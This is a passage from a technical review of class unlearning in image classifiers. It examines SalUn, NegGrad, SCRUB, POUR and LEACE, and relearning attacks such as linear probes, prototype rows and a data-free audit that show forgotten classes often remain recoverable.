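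All three versions brought output forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero. To see what remained, Habbati and colleagues averaged the features of five images from the forgotten class and measured how often held-out images of the class were nearest to that average. This "prototype recovery" was 93.2% with SalUn's mask, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% with no mask. The retrained reference scored 41.5% and an untrained network 25.5%.

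Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, so they also ran an equivalence test to check whether the difference was within a preset margin of 5 points either way. The three versions passed on CIFAR-10 under both prototype recovery and a linear probe. A mask based on Fisher information, another measure of each weight's importance, gave the same result, which is less surprising because it selects nearly the same weights as SalUn's mask.

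On CIFAR-100, prototype recovery was between 25.5% and 27.4% for the three versions and 25.5% for the reference. The reference scored only about three points above an untrained network, so this measure can barely detect good forgetting. It also varies so much between classes that Habbati and colleagues estimate they would need about 40 classes to establish equivalence. The linear probe varies less, and its results for the three masks were equivalent within 0.6 points.

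SalUn's mask was only weakly specific to the forgotten class. Two random masks of this size have an overlap of 0.333, where overlap is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's masks for two different classes had an overlap of 0.397, and a class's mask had an overlap of 0.395 with one computed from the retained images. The mask therefore mostly selects weights that matter for any class.

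Another result suggests that the labels were not random. For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the most common wrong prediction was the next class in the dataset's standard order. Airplanes were mistaken for automobiles, automobiles for birds, and so on, with the last class, trucks, mistaken for airplanes. The code probably gave every forgotten image the next label. The paper attributes the pattern to the geometry of the features, but that is unlikely to explain why 96% of automobiles were classified as birds. All the masks used the same labeling procedure, so the comparison between them still holds, but it may not extend to random labels.

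### Why the mask made no difference

Habbati and colleagues attribute the equivalence to the gradient being concentrated in the late layers. Before masking, the last two of the network's four blocks and the head account for about 92% of the forget set's squared gradient on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100, so all the masks should change mostly these layers. Consistent with this, the features in the first three blocks keep a CKA of at least 0.9 with those of the original network after unlearning, and most of the change is in the fourth block.

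The word "concentration" is misleading here, though, because the paper's figures on the mask imply that these late layers hold about 94% of all the weights. An evenly spread gradient would therefore give them a share of about 94%, which is close to the 92% reported and higher than the 81%. Likewise, a random mask also puts about 94% of its weights in these layers. Late layers dominate the update largely because they are so big. This has little to do with forgetting, since the retained images give a similar distribution, with about 95% of their squared gradient in the late layers on CIFAR-10.

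### Forgetting with the last layers frozen

In the paper's most informative experiment, Habbati and colleagues reversed which layers unlearning could change. They froze the fourth block and the head and updated only the earlier layers, which make up 24.8% of the weights. The percentages below are averages over ten classes and three seeds.

| Network | Output forget accuracy | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-10 | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-100 |
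|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 0 | 98.0 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Last block and head frozen | 0 to 4 | 96.8 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 59.0 |
| Retrained reference | 0 | 91.8 | 87.4 | 41.5 | 25.4 |

The network still stopped predicting the class, even though its head was unchanged. Changes in the early layers altered the fourth block's input, which moved the final features to where the head no longer predicted the class. Changing only the backbone can therefore cause forgetting at the output, as can changing only the head. The paper acknowledges that the result also refutes the idea that updates have to reach the late layers to suppress a class.

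The class still remained linearly separable regardless of which layers unlearning changed. Probe accuracy is equivalent for SalUn and the frozen version on both datasets, and about 5 points higher for the frozen version than for the reference. Unlearning can thus change a network's features enough that its own head fails on the class, while a new head can still use them easily.

The probe's absolute scores may be inflated. SalUn's 98.0% and 92.5% are higher than the original networks' accuracy on held-out images of the same classes, which averaged about 95% and 81%. The scores may include images used to fit the probe, which would also help explain why this reference reaches 91.8% when Gao and colleagues' reached 77%. The 5-point gap is more useful than the absolute scores, but it too might change on new images.

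Prototype recovery gives different results on CIFAR-100. The original network scores 67.9%, the network unlearned with its late layers frozen scores 59.0%, and SalUn falls to the reference's level. An auditor using only this measure would conclude that SalUn had matched retraining, although the probe can still separate the forgotten class more easily in the SalUn network than in the reference. Changing the late layers seems to alter the distances between images without removing the boundary between classes. Five images may also be too few to locate the centre of a scattered class. Gao and colleagues used the full class mean in their own SalUn networks and correctly classified 86% of forgotten CIFAR-100 images.

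A variant with three times the learning rate gave similar results but lowered retain accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3 to 6 points. All these runs use one architecture and one kind of unlearning loss, based on wrong labels, so they can't show that every loss leaves the class separable.

### Methods that do change the features

Other losses remove more of the class information. NegGrad+, SCRUB and SVD projection substantially lowered probe accuracy in Gao and colleagues' whole-network runs on one CIFAR-10 class, although the head-only runs show that these methods could have reached zero accuracy on that class at the output without changing the backbone. *Source-Free Class Relearning*, which uses a different attack, also reports relatively low recovery for NegGrad+.

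Seo and colleagues found a similar spread with their own networks. Their NegGrad uses only gradient ascent on the forget set. They also tested a version that alternates gradient ascent with fine-tuning on retained images. Fisher forgetting adds noise to weights according to their importance. CF-k fine-tunes only the last few layers, while EU-k resets those layers and retrains them from scratch. Both methods use only retained images.

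| Network, one CIFAR-10 class | Dimensional alignment | Probe, forgotten class | Probe, retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Retrained reference | 0.79 | 65.4 | 92.1 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.37 | 88.5 | 90.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.60 | 81.8 | 90.6 |
| CF-k | 0.60 | 81.3 | 92.1 |
| NegGrad with fine-tuning | 0.67 | 75.8 | 91.6 |
| SCRUB | 0.41 | 74.7 | 92.0 |
| EU-k | 0.73 | 68.1 | 90.7 |
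| NegGrad | 0.55 | 66.8 | 90.2 |

NegGrad comes within 1.4 points of the reference on the forgotten class and loses about 2 points on the other classes. It doesn't arrange the features as retraining does, since its dimensional alignment gets only about halfway to the level retraining reaches. It is also hard to stop at the right moment, because both probe accuracies change suddenly during training and get worse if training continues.

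The same method can also behave differently in different settings. Random Label and SalUn left the forgotten class looking almost untouched in Jeon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 plots, but in the ImageNet experiments of *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, both methods scatter the forgotten classes across the feature space, as does gradient ascent. That paper concludes that existing algorithms primarily modify only the last layer, which is too broad even for its own results.

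CF-k and EU-k come closest to showing where the class information is. Both keep the early layers, which trained on the forgotten class, and train the late layers without it. The probe reaches 81.3% with CF-k, which starts the late layers from their old weights, and 68.1% with EU-k, which starts them afresh. The EU-k result is close to the reference's 65.4%. So most of the separability added by training on the class seems to be in the late layers, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't fully erase it. This fits with Habbati and colleagues' results, where the late layers could change freely but started from weights that already separated the class, and the loss never required them to stop separating it.

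Methods that reset layers need enough data to retrain them. Seo and colleagues allowed each method only as many retained images as there were forgotten ones, which is 5,000 for a CIFAR-10 class and 500 for a Tiny-ImageNet class. On Tiny-ImageNet, EU-k's probe accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 12.8%, compared with 24.0% for the reference, but its probe accuracy on the retained classes also fell to 19.1%, compared with 58.0% for the reference.

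## Recovery with few real examples or none

A probe trained on 5,000 labelled images of the forgotten class may learn much of that class from the labels. Researchers have therefore tried to recover classes with five images, one image, or no real data. These attacks still need a retrained reference, because they also work on networks that never saw the class.

### A new row from five images

Ha and colleagues call their method the Prototypical Relearning Attack. It needs no gradient training and changes only the forgotten class's row in the head:

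1. Pass k images of the class through the unlearned backbone and average their feature vectors: p = (φᵤ(x₁) + … + φᵤ(xₖ)) / k.
2. Scale the average to length one, ŵ = p/‖p‖, and set the new offset to zero.
3. Replace the class's old row wᵤ with αŵ + (1 − α)wᵤ, and mix the offsets in the same proportion.

The main experiments use five images per class, and Ha and colleagues report that even one can be effective. They choose α so that accuracy on the retained classes falls by no more than one point, because the model's owner would then be unlikely to notice the attack. Measuring this drop also requires labelled images of the retained classes.

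Four of the methods they attack have not yet appeared in this report. DELETE trains the network to reproduce the original model's probabilities with the forgotten class masked out. Boundary Expand adds an output, trains the network to assign the forgotten images to it, and then deletes it. Learn to Unlearn makes the network misclassify the forgotten images, while using adversarial examples and a penalty on weight changes to protect other knowledge. UNSC confines unlearning to a subspace found by singular value decomposition.

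The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class after the attack and accuracy on the retained classes before it. Both are percentages on training images, averaged over three runs with a ResNet-18.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class: after attack | CIFAR-10: retained classes | CIFAR-100, 10 classes: after attack | CIFAR-100: retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 58.7 | 100.0 | 44.6 | 100.0 |
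| Boundary Expand | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SalUn | 95.3 | 98.2 | 11.7 | 22.9 |
| DELETE | 83.8 | 100.0 | 31.7 | 98.8 |
| Boundary Shrink | 73.0 | 93.8 | 8.8 | 12.9 |
| UNSC | 71.1 | 100.0 | 73.6 | 99.8 |
| Random Label | 64.1 | 99.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Fisher forgetting | 23.9 | 94.0 | 96.7 | 99.9 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 22.3 | 97.4 | 11.8 | 93.1 |
| NegGrad (ascent only) | 2.5 | 87.7 | 11.0 | 16.4 |

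Retraining the last layer on five images recovers 59% of a CIFAR-10 class from a network that never trained on it. Six unlearning methods score higher, though Random Label does so by only 5 points. The comparison favours recovery from the unlearned networks because they trained on these images before unlearning, while the reference network did not. Boundary Expand fails completely because it trains the network to distinguish the forgotten images from the others, then removes only the output assigned to them. On CIFAR-100, several low scores mean little because unlearning had already destroyed most of the network's accuracy.

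For face recognition, Ha and colleagues removed 500 people from a network trained on the CASIA-WebFace dataset. With five photographs of each person, the attack reached 25% on the network unlearned with DELETE and 79% on the retrained control. A good face network can recognise new people from a few photographs, so the attack's success on the retrained network doesn't show that unlearning failed. Yet the retrained network does badly by Ha and colleagues' own standard, which is that the removed identity should be hard to recover by any route.

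The size of the gap also depends on α. With α at 1, the attack recovers 59% from the CIFAR-10 reference, 91% from DELETE and 97% from SalUn. At 0.6, it recovers 2%, 29% and 76%. This is partly because the attack changes only one row of the head. Choosing the largest cosine is the same as choosing the nearest prototype only if every row is a prototype of length one. Here the other rows are trained and have their own lengths and offsets, so one of them can score higher than the new row even when the forgotten images cluster tightly around p. A low recovery score is therefore weak evidence that the features have lost the class.

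### An audit that uses no real data

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (September 2026) removes the real examples altogether. Its audit assumes access to the unlearned network's weights and knowledge of which class it was meant to forget. It works on made-up feature vectors, so it needs neither images nor the backbone until the final test:

1. Draw random vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution, with as many entries as the network's features, and classify them with the unlearned head.
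2. For each retained class, collect a large pool of vectors that the head assigns to it. On CIFAR-10, each pool has 500,000.
3. Keep the vectors with the highest confidence in each pool, 500 per class on CIFAR-10, and label them as that class. They stand in for the retained data.
4. Take the same number with the lowest confidence and relabel them as the forgotten class.
5. Train the head on both sets with cross-entropy while the backbone stays frozen.
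6. Measure accuracy on real test images.

For CIFAR-10, this generates 4,500 synthetic examples of the forgotten class and 4,500 of the others in a second or two. The low-confidence vectors should lie near the boundaries between classes. They are not meant to resemble real features, and about half their entries are negative, which is impossible for the output of a ReLU, a common operation that sets negative values to zero.

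The method uses a held-out validation set to choose which version of the trained head to keep. The appendix doesn't specify whether this set contains real images. If it does, the method uses real data to choose when to stop training, even though the training examples contain none.

### The alignment condition

The paper's Proposition 1 states when the synthetic examples update the head in a useful direction. For a real image of the forgotten class f, with features z, the margin of f over a retained class j is (w_f − w_j)·z, ignoring offsets. The head predicts f when the margin of f over every retained class is positive.

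Take one gradient step of size η on the synthetic forgotten examples s, where p_f(s) and p_j(s) are the head's probabilities for the two classes. Cross-entropy moves w_f by η times the average of (1 − p_f(s))s, and w_j by −η times the average of p_j(s)s. Subtracting the two, and averaging over real forgotten images, gives

average change in margin = η · avg[ (1 − p_f(s) + p_j(s)) s ] · μ_E = η ( μ_S·μ_E + rⱼ )

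where μ_S is the mean of the synthetic forgotten examples and μ_E is the mean of the real forgotten features. The remainder rⱼ is the error from replacing the factor 1 − p_f(s) + p_j(s) by one. The margin is therefore certain to grow on average if

μ_S·μ_E > |rⱼ|

This means the synthetic examples needn't look like the real class, as long as their mean points sufficiently towards the real class's mean. But the result covers only one step and only the forgotten half of the training set, and it concerns the average margin instead of accuracy. The condition is sufficient, so relearning may also succeed without it.

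The condition explains little of what the paper measures. On CIFAR-10, μ_S·μ_E is negative for all ten retrained networks, yet the audit still recovers part of the class from each. Bad Teacher unlearns a class by training a student to imitate a competent teacher on retained images and an incompetent one on forgotten images. The audit recovers most from the ten networks unlearned this way, although μ_S·μ_E is slightly negative for all of them too, between −0.02 and −0.08.

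The offsets, which the proposition leaves out, probably account for much of this. The same gradient step raises the forgotten class's offset and lowers the others, which adds η · avg[1 − p_f(s) + p_j(s)] to the margin. That average was 1.013 in the paper's measurement of one Bad Teacher network, so the offsets contribute about +1.01η, compared with −0.08η from the alignment term.

Raising the offset favours the forgotten class for every image, including retained ones. The confident synthetic examples then keep the head from losing the retained classes. Together, the two sets train the head to predict the forgotten label whenever no retained class scores well, which is the "none of the above" rule that can let a probe identify an unseen class.

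### The Relearning Score

A head that calls every image an airplane recovers all the airplanes, so the paper combines recovery with the damage to retained classes. With accuracies on test images written as fractions, it defines

R_r = 1 − (loss of retain accuracy during relearning, or 0 if there is none)

R_f = gain in forget accuracy during relearning, or 0 if there is none

RS = 2 R_r R_f / (R_r + R_f)

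The Relearning Score (RS) is the harmonic mean of R_r and R_f. ΔRS is the unlearned network's RS minus that of a network retrained without the same class. For example, the audit raises accuracy on airplanes from 0% to 37.9% in the network retrained without them, and lowers retain accuracy from 95.19% to 92.67%. So R_r is 0.975, R_f is 0.379 and RS is 0.55. SalUn's RS on airplanes is 0.83, so its ΔRS is 0.28.

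RS can be higher than the share of images recovered, so it is easy to misread as that share. If retain accuracy doesn't change, recovering a third of the class gives an RS of 0.5. Moderate damage to retain accuracy also barely lowers RS, because a ten-point loss only reduces R_r to 0.9.

### Which methods exceed the reference

The paper applied its audit and the prototype attack to the same ResNet-18 networks, each of which had forgotten one class. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class's test images after each attack, averaged over ten classes per dataset. Before either attack, this accuracy was below 4%, except on CIFAR-10 for NegGrad, Random Label, Boundary Shrink, Learn to Unlearn and SalUn, where it was 8% to 13%.

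| Network | CIFAR-10: five images | CIFAR-10: no data | CIFAR-100: five images | CIFAR-100: no data | Tiny-ImageNet: five images | Tiny-ImageNet: no data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 10.5 | 32.7 | 39.6 | 46.7 | 4.2 | 39.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 4.8 | 32.0 | 26.3 | 33.5 | 47.6 | 37.8 |
| NegGrad | 25.0 | 56.8 | 41.3 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 33.6 |
| NegGrad+ | 1.8 | 23.1 | 52.1 | 69.3 | 37.0 | 30.6 |
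| Random Label | 41.5 | 71.6 | 58.2 | 81.9 | 59.2 | 49.6 |
| Boundary Shrink | 40.9 | 70.5 | 58.2 | 82.0 | 48.2 | 24.8 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 24.8 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 77.7 | 54.2 | 38.0 |
| SCRUB | 1.4 | 33.2 | 47.2 | 75.0 | 59.2 | 35.8 |
| Bad Teacher | 70.9 | 96.2 | 88.3 | 97.1 | 86.2 | 44.2 |
| SalUn | 44.4 | 80.9 | 41.1 | 35.7 | 57.8 | 22.8 |
| DELETE | 75.9 | 95.2 | 55.0 | 61.4 | 48.4 | 33.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the source-free audit recovers more from seven of the ten methods than from the reference, and by far the most from Bad Teacher and DELETE. Fine-tuning and SCRUB are level with the reference, and NegGrad+ is below it. On CIFAR-100, eight methods exceed the reference, while fine-tuning and SalUn do not. On Tiny-ImageNet, only Random Label is clearly above the reference.

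The paper's headline figures look worse because they are the highest ΔRS among the ten classes. By that measure, every method exceeds the reference on every dataset. Bad Teacher reaches +0.77 on CIFAR-10, +0.58 on CIFAR-100 and +0.41 on Tiny-ImageNet. The maximum is useful for finding the worst case, but it is a poor guide to how a method performs in general. For example, NegGrad+ has a maximum of +0.11 on CIFAR-10 but scores below the reference on seven of the ten classes.

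The two attacks give very different results on Tiny-ImageNet. With five real images per class, all ten methods score at least 30 points above the reference, but without data most score below it. The reference scores 4% with five images and 39% with none. Real examples are unlikely to make a class harder to find. More likely, the prototype's row often scores lower than the trained rows around it, whereas the audit can adjust the whole head. Different choices of α would also help explain why the reference scores 10.5% here on CIFAR-10 and 58.7% in Ha and colleagues' own experiment.

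### Comparison with a labelled probe

An appendix to the paper also reports results for ordinary linear probes, trained with real labels on the same frozen backbones. The figures below are averages over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, measured on test images.

| Network | Linear probe | Source-free audit |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 79.9 | 32.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.6 | 32.0 |
| Random Label | 89.7 | 71.6 |
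| Boundary Shrink | 89.4 | 70.5 |
| NegGrad | 86.0 | 56.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 81.8 | 23.1 |

The reference's 80% is close to the 77% that Gao and colleagues found and far from the 45% in *Erased, but Not Gone*. This makes it more plausible that the 45% comes from a briefly trained probe.

The audit can miss class information that remains in a network's features. The fine-tuned network's features separate the forgotten class best of all the networks in this table, 13 points better than the reference, but the audit recovers no more from it than from the reference. Fine-tuning doesn't train the network to be uncertain about forgotten images, so the head may confidently assign many of them to similar classes. A rule that relabels only uncertain cases would then miss them. NegGrad+ scores 2 points above the reference under the probe but 10 below it under the audit, so a low audit score doesn't imply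 a low probe score.

### What recovery without data shows

*Source-Free Class Relearning* argues that attacks with real labels may build a new region for the class, whereas recovery without data shows that the features themselves retain usable structure. Such recovery does show this, but so does any linear probe that succeeds on held-out images. The audit's advantage is that it retrains the head without using real examples to locate the class in the features.

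It does steer the head toward regions where the old head was unsure, which works much better for some unlearning methods than others. In the Bad Teacher networks, the average confidence is 0.96 on correctly classified retained images and 0.26 on forgotten images that the head assigns to a retained class. Birds have the smallest gap and also the lowest Relearning Score under this method. Imitating an incompetent teacher probably created this uncertainty, so the structure that the audit exploits may come partly from unlearning rather than from the original training. A positive ΔRS would then still show that the network differs from a retrained one, but not that the old features had survived.

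Results from the retrained networks further limit the claim. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, these networks have Relearning Scores of 0.22 to 0.69, although they never trained on the forgotten class. On Tiny-ImageNet, the audit recovers an average of 85% from retrained ViT-B/16 networks and 78% from retrained Swin-T networks, another kind of vision transformer. The original transformers' accuracy of 86% to 89% on this dataset suggests pretraining on ImageNet, in which case the retrained networks had probably seen the classes during pretraining. According to the paper, a high score with a ΔRS near zero is not evidence of structure specific to the forgotten class.

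Forgetting ten classes at once is a better test, because a "none of the above" rule could get at most 10% right on average. On ten CIFAR-100 classes, the audit recovers 60.5% after fine-tuning, 52.6% after SalUn and 42.2% after Random Label, so these networks must hold information about the individual classes. Bad Teacher, which allows the most recovery when one class is missing, reaches only 14.5%.

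Some of that information could be in the head. The audit uses the unlearned head's scores for the forgotten classes to decide which forgotten label each uncertain vector gets. Fine-tuning may have left the head's rows for those classes pointing in roughly the same directions as before. In a retrained network, those rows never had images of their classes to learn from, and the audit recovers nothing. That result doesn't mean that the features lack the classes, since Gao and colleagues used a labelled probe to find ten unseen classes in a retrained network.

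A failed audit is also weak evidence of forgetting because the result can depend on which random vectors are used. In repeated audits of one Bad Teacher network, with its features unchanged, ordinary Gaussian vectors recovered 98.6% of the class. Setting their negative entries to zero still recovered 88.2%, but flipping those entries to positive recovered only 0.1%.

### Fine-tuning the whole network

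The attacks described so far leave the backbone frozen. Relearning that can update every weight can reach information that a new head cannot use, but it isn't necessarily a stronger attack when only a few examples are available. Ha and colleagues found that one pass of fine-tuning on a few forgotten images generally failed to restore a class that their prototype attack recovered. Boundary Shrink was a partial exception, but accuracy on the retained classes fell sharply.

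Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), studied the unlearning of individual examples instead of classes. In their main experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had to forget 500 of the 5,000 airplane images. They chose the most atypical ones, which a network tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the whole network on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten images.

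Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the forgotten images from around 50% to nearly 100% in models unlearned with SCRUB, Random Label or Circuit Breakers, which pushes the features of forgotten examples away from their original values. The retrained reference stayed just under 50% after the same fine-tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same contrast when the 500 atypical images came from all ten classes.

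This control is cleaner than any available in class unlearning. The attack uses none of the forgotten images, so the network can't learn them directly from it. The retrained reference was trained on the other 4,500 airplane images, so both networks can use general knowledge of the class, but that knowledge isn't enough to classify the atypical images correctly. When accuracy recovers only in the unlearned network, the extra information must come from its earlier training on the forgotten images.

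The experiment must use atypical images. A retrained network already classifies typical airplanes almost perfectly and randomly chosen ones nearly as well, so relearning could not measurably improve accuracy on either.

The experiment has no direct equivalent for a whole class. When the retain set contains no airplanes, fine-tuning on it is itself an unlearning method. To recover the label "airplane", an attacker has to supply some real or synthetic examples of it, and these may teach the model the class as well as reveal what remains of it. The retrained reference model can then improve too, as it did in the five-image relearning test in *Erased, but Not Gone*.

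Siddiqui and colleagues also tried relearning with test images, which the network had never trained on, instead of the retain set. Recovery was somewhat weaker, so the retained images seem to help bring back the forgotten ones partly because the network had already trained on them. Rounding the weights to lower precision can restore unlearned knowledge in language models, but it did not do so in these networks.

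Because every weight can change, the recovery doesn't show whether the information was in the head or the backbone. The straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted how easily a network relearned. SCRUB, Random Label and Circuit Breakers kept this distance small, and their networks relearned easily. Siddiqui and colleagues then tried adding random noise to all the weights before fine-tuning on the retain set and, in a separate method, directly rewarding distance from the original weights. Both made relearning much harder, but the most resistant networks also had the lowest test accuracy.

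## Unlearning methods built to remove features

Several unlearning methods try to change the features themselves, so that a newly trained head would also fail on the forgotten class. Such a method has removed the class selectively only if the probe and the network's own head both do badly on it while accuracy on the retained classes stays high. No single measurement is enough, because a ruined backbone also lowers the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class, and unlearning only in the head reduces the network's own accuracy on that class to zero while leaving the retained classes intact.

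### Rebuilding the head from class means

When the head can move, an unlearning loss can fall simply because the forgotten class's row turns away from its features. Gao and colleagues rule this out with a class-mean classifier, whose rows always point towards the class means:

1. Pass the whole training set, including the forget set, through the backbone and compute the mean feature vector μₖ of each class.
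2. Subtract the average of these means, μ_G, and scale the result to length one: wₖ = (μₖ − μ_G)/‖μₖ − μ_G‖.
3. Use these vectors as the head's rows and freeze the head.
4. Update the backbone for one pass over the data, using the loss of any gradient-based method.
5. Rebuild the head from the new features, and repeat for three or four passes in all.

If the backbone moved all the airplane features together elsewhere in the space, the next rebuild would move the airplane row with them. To lower accuracy on airplanes permanently, the backbone has to mix their features with those of other classes. The table compares each method's usual head with the class-mean head for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class.

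| Method | Output forget accuracy: usual | Class-mean | Probe forget accuracy: usual | Class-mean | Retain accuracy: usual | Class-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Label | 0.00 | 80.70 | 92.49 | 85.71 | 92.93 | 94.27 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 78.07 | 92.57 | 84.68 | 93.19 | 94.33 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 54.50 | 67.09 | 68.02 | 92.85 | 91.87 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 33.78 | 74.79 | 60.68 | 91.37 | 92.51 |
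| UNSIR | 0.48 | 12.91 | 85.29 | 31.16 | 91.84 | 91.79 |

With SalUn, the probe's forget accuracy falls by 8 points but remains 7 points above the retrained reference's 77.35%, and the model's own head now classifies 78% of the forgotten images correctly instead of none. UNSIR does much better, reducing the probe's forget accuracy to 31% with hardly any change in retain accuracy. Its own head classifies 13% of the forgotten images correctly.

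The operator can easily remove the higher output accuracy after unlearning by deleting the forgotten class's row in the last layer. This brings output forget accuracy to zero and cannot lower accuracy on the other classes. Probe accuracy on the backbone is therefore the more important result.

The comparison also mixes the effect of the class-mean head with the effect of changed training settings. In the class-mean versions on CIFAR-10, Random Label and SalUn ran at 20 times their usual learning rate, and SCRUB at 50 times. Only NegGrad+ and UNSIR kept the same learning rate and number of passes. The class-mean head lowered UNSIR's probe accuracy by 54 points and left NegGrad+'s about the same.

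Gao and colleagues claim that the class-mean versions "consistently" have significantly lower probe forget accuracy than the retrained reference. The next table gives these versions' excess recovery in percentage points. A negative value supports the claim.

| Class-mean version | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
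|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Label | +8.4 | +14.1 | −26.0 | +5.5 | −13.6 | +6.2 |
| SalUn | +7.3 | +16.1 | −25.8 | +6.3 | −5.2 | +15.8 |
| NegGrad+ | −9.3 | +8.0 | −30.0 | −10.3 | −5.2 | +23.5 |
| SCRUB | −16.7 | −4.6 | −29.6 | −2.6 | −9.6 | +23.9 |
| UNSIR | −46.2 | −38.7 | −50.0 | −40.0 | −19.6 | −7.3 |

Only 19 of the 30 values are negative, and five of those come from the single CIFAR-100 class, where even the original network is 10 points below the reference. When the methods forget several classes, six of 15 values are negative, three of them UNSIR's. The results better support a weaker claim, that the class-mean head gives a lower probe accuracy than the same method's usual head. This is true in 28 of 30 cases, and the two exceptions differ by about a point. Retain accuracy drops only slightly on CIFAR-10, but it is 3 to 4 points below the original network's when the methods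 forget one Tiny-ImageNet class.

UNSIR can mix airplanes with the other classes without hurting accuracy on those classes if the airplanes spread out. Suppose the airplanes' features are distributed evenly among the nine retained classes and are indistinguishable from theirs. Each retained class's part of the feature space then holds its 5,000 training images and about 556 airplanes. The head with the fewest errors always predicts the retained class, so it misses every airplane, but the mixing causes no errors on retained images. An attacker could give airplanes more weight when training the probe, but the probe would then misclassify about nine more retained images for each airplane it recovered.

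A low probe score can also understate what a linear head can do. On one CIFAR-100 class, with the ViT-S/16 transformer, the probe reaches only 23% to 25% accuracy for the class-mean versions of Random Label, SalUn and NegGrad+, while the models' own heads, which are also linear, reach 53% to 56%. The probe is trained to minimise loss over all hundred classes, apparently at the expense of accuracy on this one.

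### POUR: projecting out the class

In a fully collapsed network, each class is a single direction in feature space, so Le and colleagues propose to forget a class by deleting its direction. The first version of their method, POUR-P, multiplies every feature vector by

P = I − wᵤwᵤᵀ / ‖wᵤ‖²

just before the head, where wᵤ is the head's row for the forgotten class u. This removes the part of the vector that lies along wᵤ. Under neural collapse, P sends the forgotten class's mean to zero and each retained mean μᵢ to μᵢ + μᵤ/(K − 1). The retained means all shorten by the same factor, and the cosine between any two changes from −1/(K − 1) to −1/(K − 2), which is the evenly spaced arrangement for one class fewer. With ten classes, the angle widens from 96.4° to 97.2°.

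POUR-D, the second version, also changes the backbone. It trains a copy of the backbone to reproduce the projected features by minimising ‖φᵤ(x) − Pφₒ(x)‖² over the forget set, and it needs no retained images.

The name stands for "provably optimal unlearning of representations", where "optimal" means that the projected network classifies the retained classes as well as any classifier could. This doesn't establish whether a new head can recover the forgotten class. The analysis assumes neural collapse, balanced classes, and features that follow a Gaussian distribution around each class mean with the same spread in every direction. Le and colleagues argue that large datasets satisfy the Gaussian assumption by the law of large numbers, but that law concerns averages and doesn't make the individual features Gaussian.

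Under the method's own assumptions, a new head can. Take the three class means from the earlier worked example, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), and project out class one. Its images land at (0, 0), and those of the other classes at (0, 0.866) and (0, −0.866). Now give the new head a row of zeros with an offset of 0.4 for class one, and the rows (0, 1) and (0, −1) without offsets for the others:

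| Image of | Projected features | Scores for classes one, two, three | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class one | (0, 0) | 0.40, 0.00, 0.00 | one |
| Class two | (0, 0.866) | 0.40, 0.87, −0.87 | two |
| Class three | (0, −0.866) | 0.40, −0.87, 0.87 | three |

The forgotten class has moved to the centre, where the head can still identify it as the class that matches none of the others. POUR-P is also easy to undo. Since W(Pφ(x)) = (WP)φ(x), the projected network gives the same outputs as the original backbone with the head WP. Anyone with the weights can read the unchanged features before the projection.

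Both versions of POUR pass the output tests in *Erased, but Not Gone*, but the probe in that study reached 83% after POUR-P and 70% after POUR-D, compared with 45% for the retrained reference. The probe was trained only briefly, which may have made POUR look more effective than it is. If forgotten features are close to zero, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient of the head's weights, so the probe has to learn the class mainly through its offset. Longer training would probably bring POUR-P closer to the original network's 98%.

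Le and colleagues report that POUR outperforms earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, at the level of both outputs and features. For features they use a Representation Unlearning Score. Its version for a retrained reference is the harmonic mean of two CKA scores against that network, one on forgotten images and one on retained images. *Erased, but Not Gone* gives the CKA values needed to calculate it for the networks in its own test:

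| Network | Representation Unlearning Score | Probe forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out retrained network | 0.86 | – |
| POUR-P | 0.74 | 83.4 |
| POUR-D | 0.74 | 70.2 |
| Original | 0.71 | 98.2 |
| SCRUB | 0.63 | 46.0 |

Both versions of POUR score higher than SCRUB, but so does the original network, which has forgotten nothing. The score is higher when a network's features resemble those of a retrained network, and the original's already do to a large extent, so the score cannot replace a probe.

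### Linear erasure and the limits of its guarantee

Research on language models and other networks has produced a method with an actual guarantee against linear classifiers. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from *LEACE* (2023), removes a labelled concept Z from feature vectors X. As *MidSteer* (2026) states the problem, it looks for the affine function f (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that minimises

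E‖f(X) − X‖²  subject to  Cov(f(X), Z) = 0

so it changes the features as little as possible while removing all covariance with the concept. The solution has a closed form, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives for a concept with two values. With μ for the mean of the features, A for the square root of their covariance matrix and A⁺ for its pseudoinverse, it is

f(x) = x − A Q A⁺ (x − μ)

A⁺ rescales the features to have equal variance in all directions, Q picks out the one direction that covaries with the concept, and A restores the original scale. Fitting f requires labels, but applying it to new examples does not.

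For a concept with two values, zero covariance between the features and the concept means that both groups have the same mean feature vector m. No linear classifier trained with a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, can then achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the features. Features with this property are called linearly guarded. The equal means are sufficient because, for a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. That average score is w·m + b for both groups, so always giving the score w·m + b would do at least as well.

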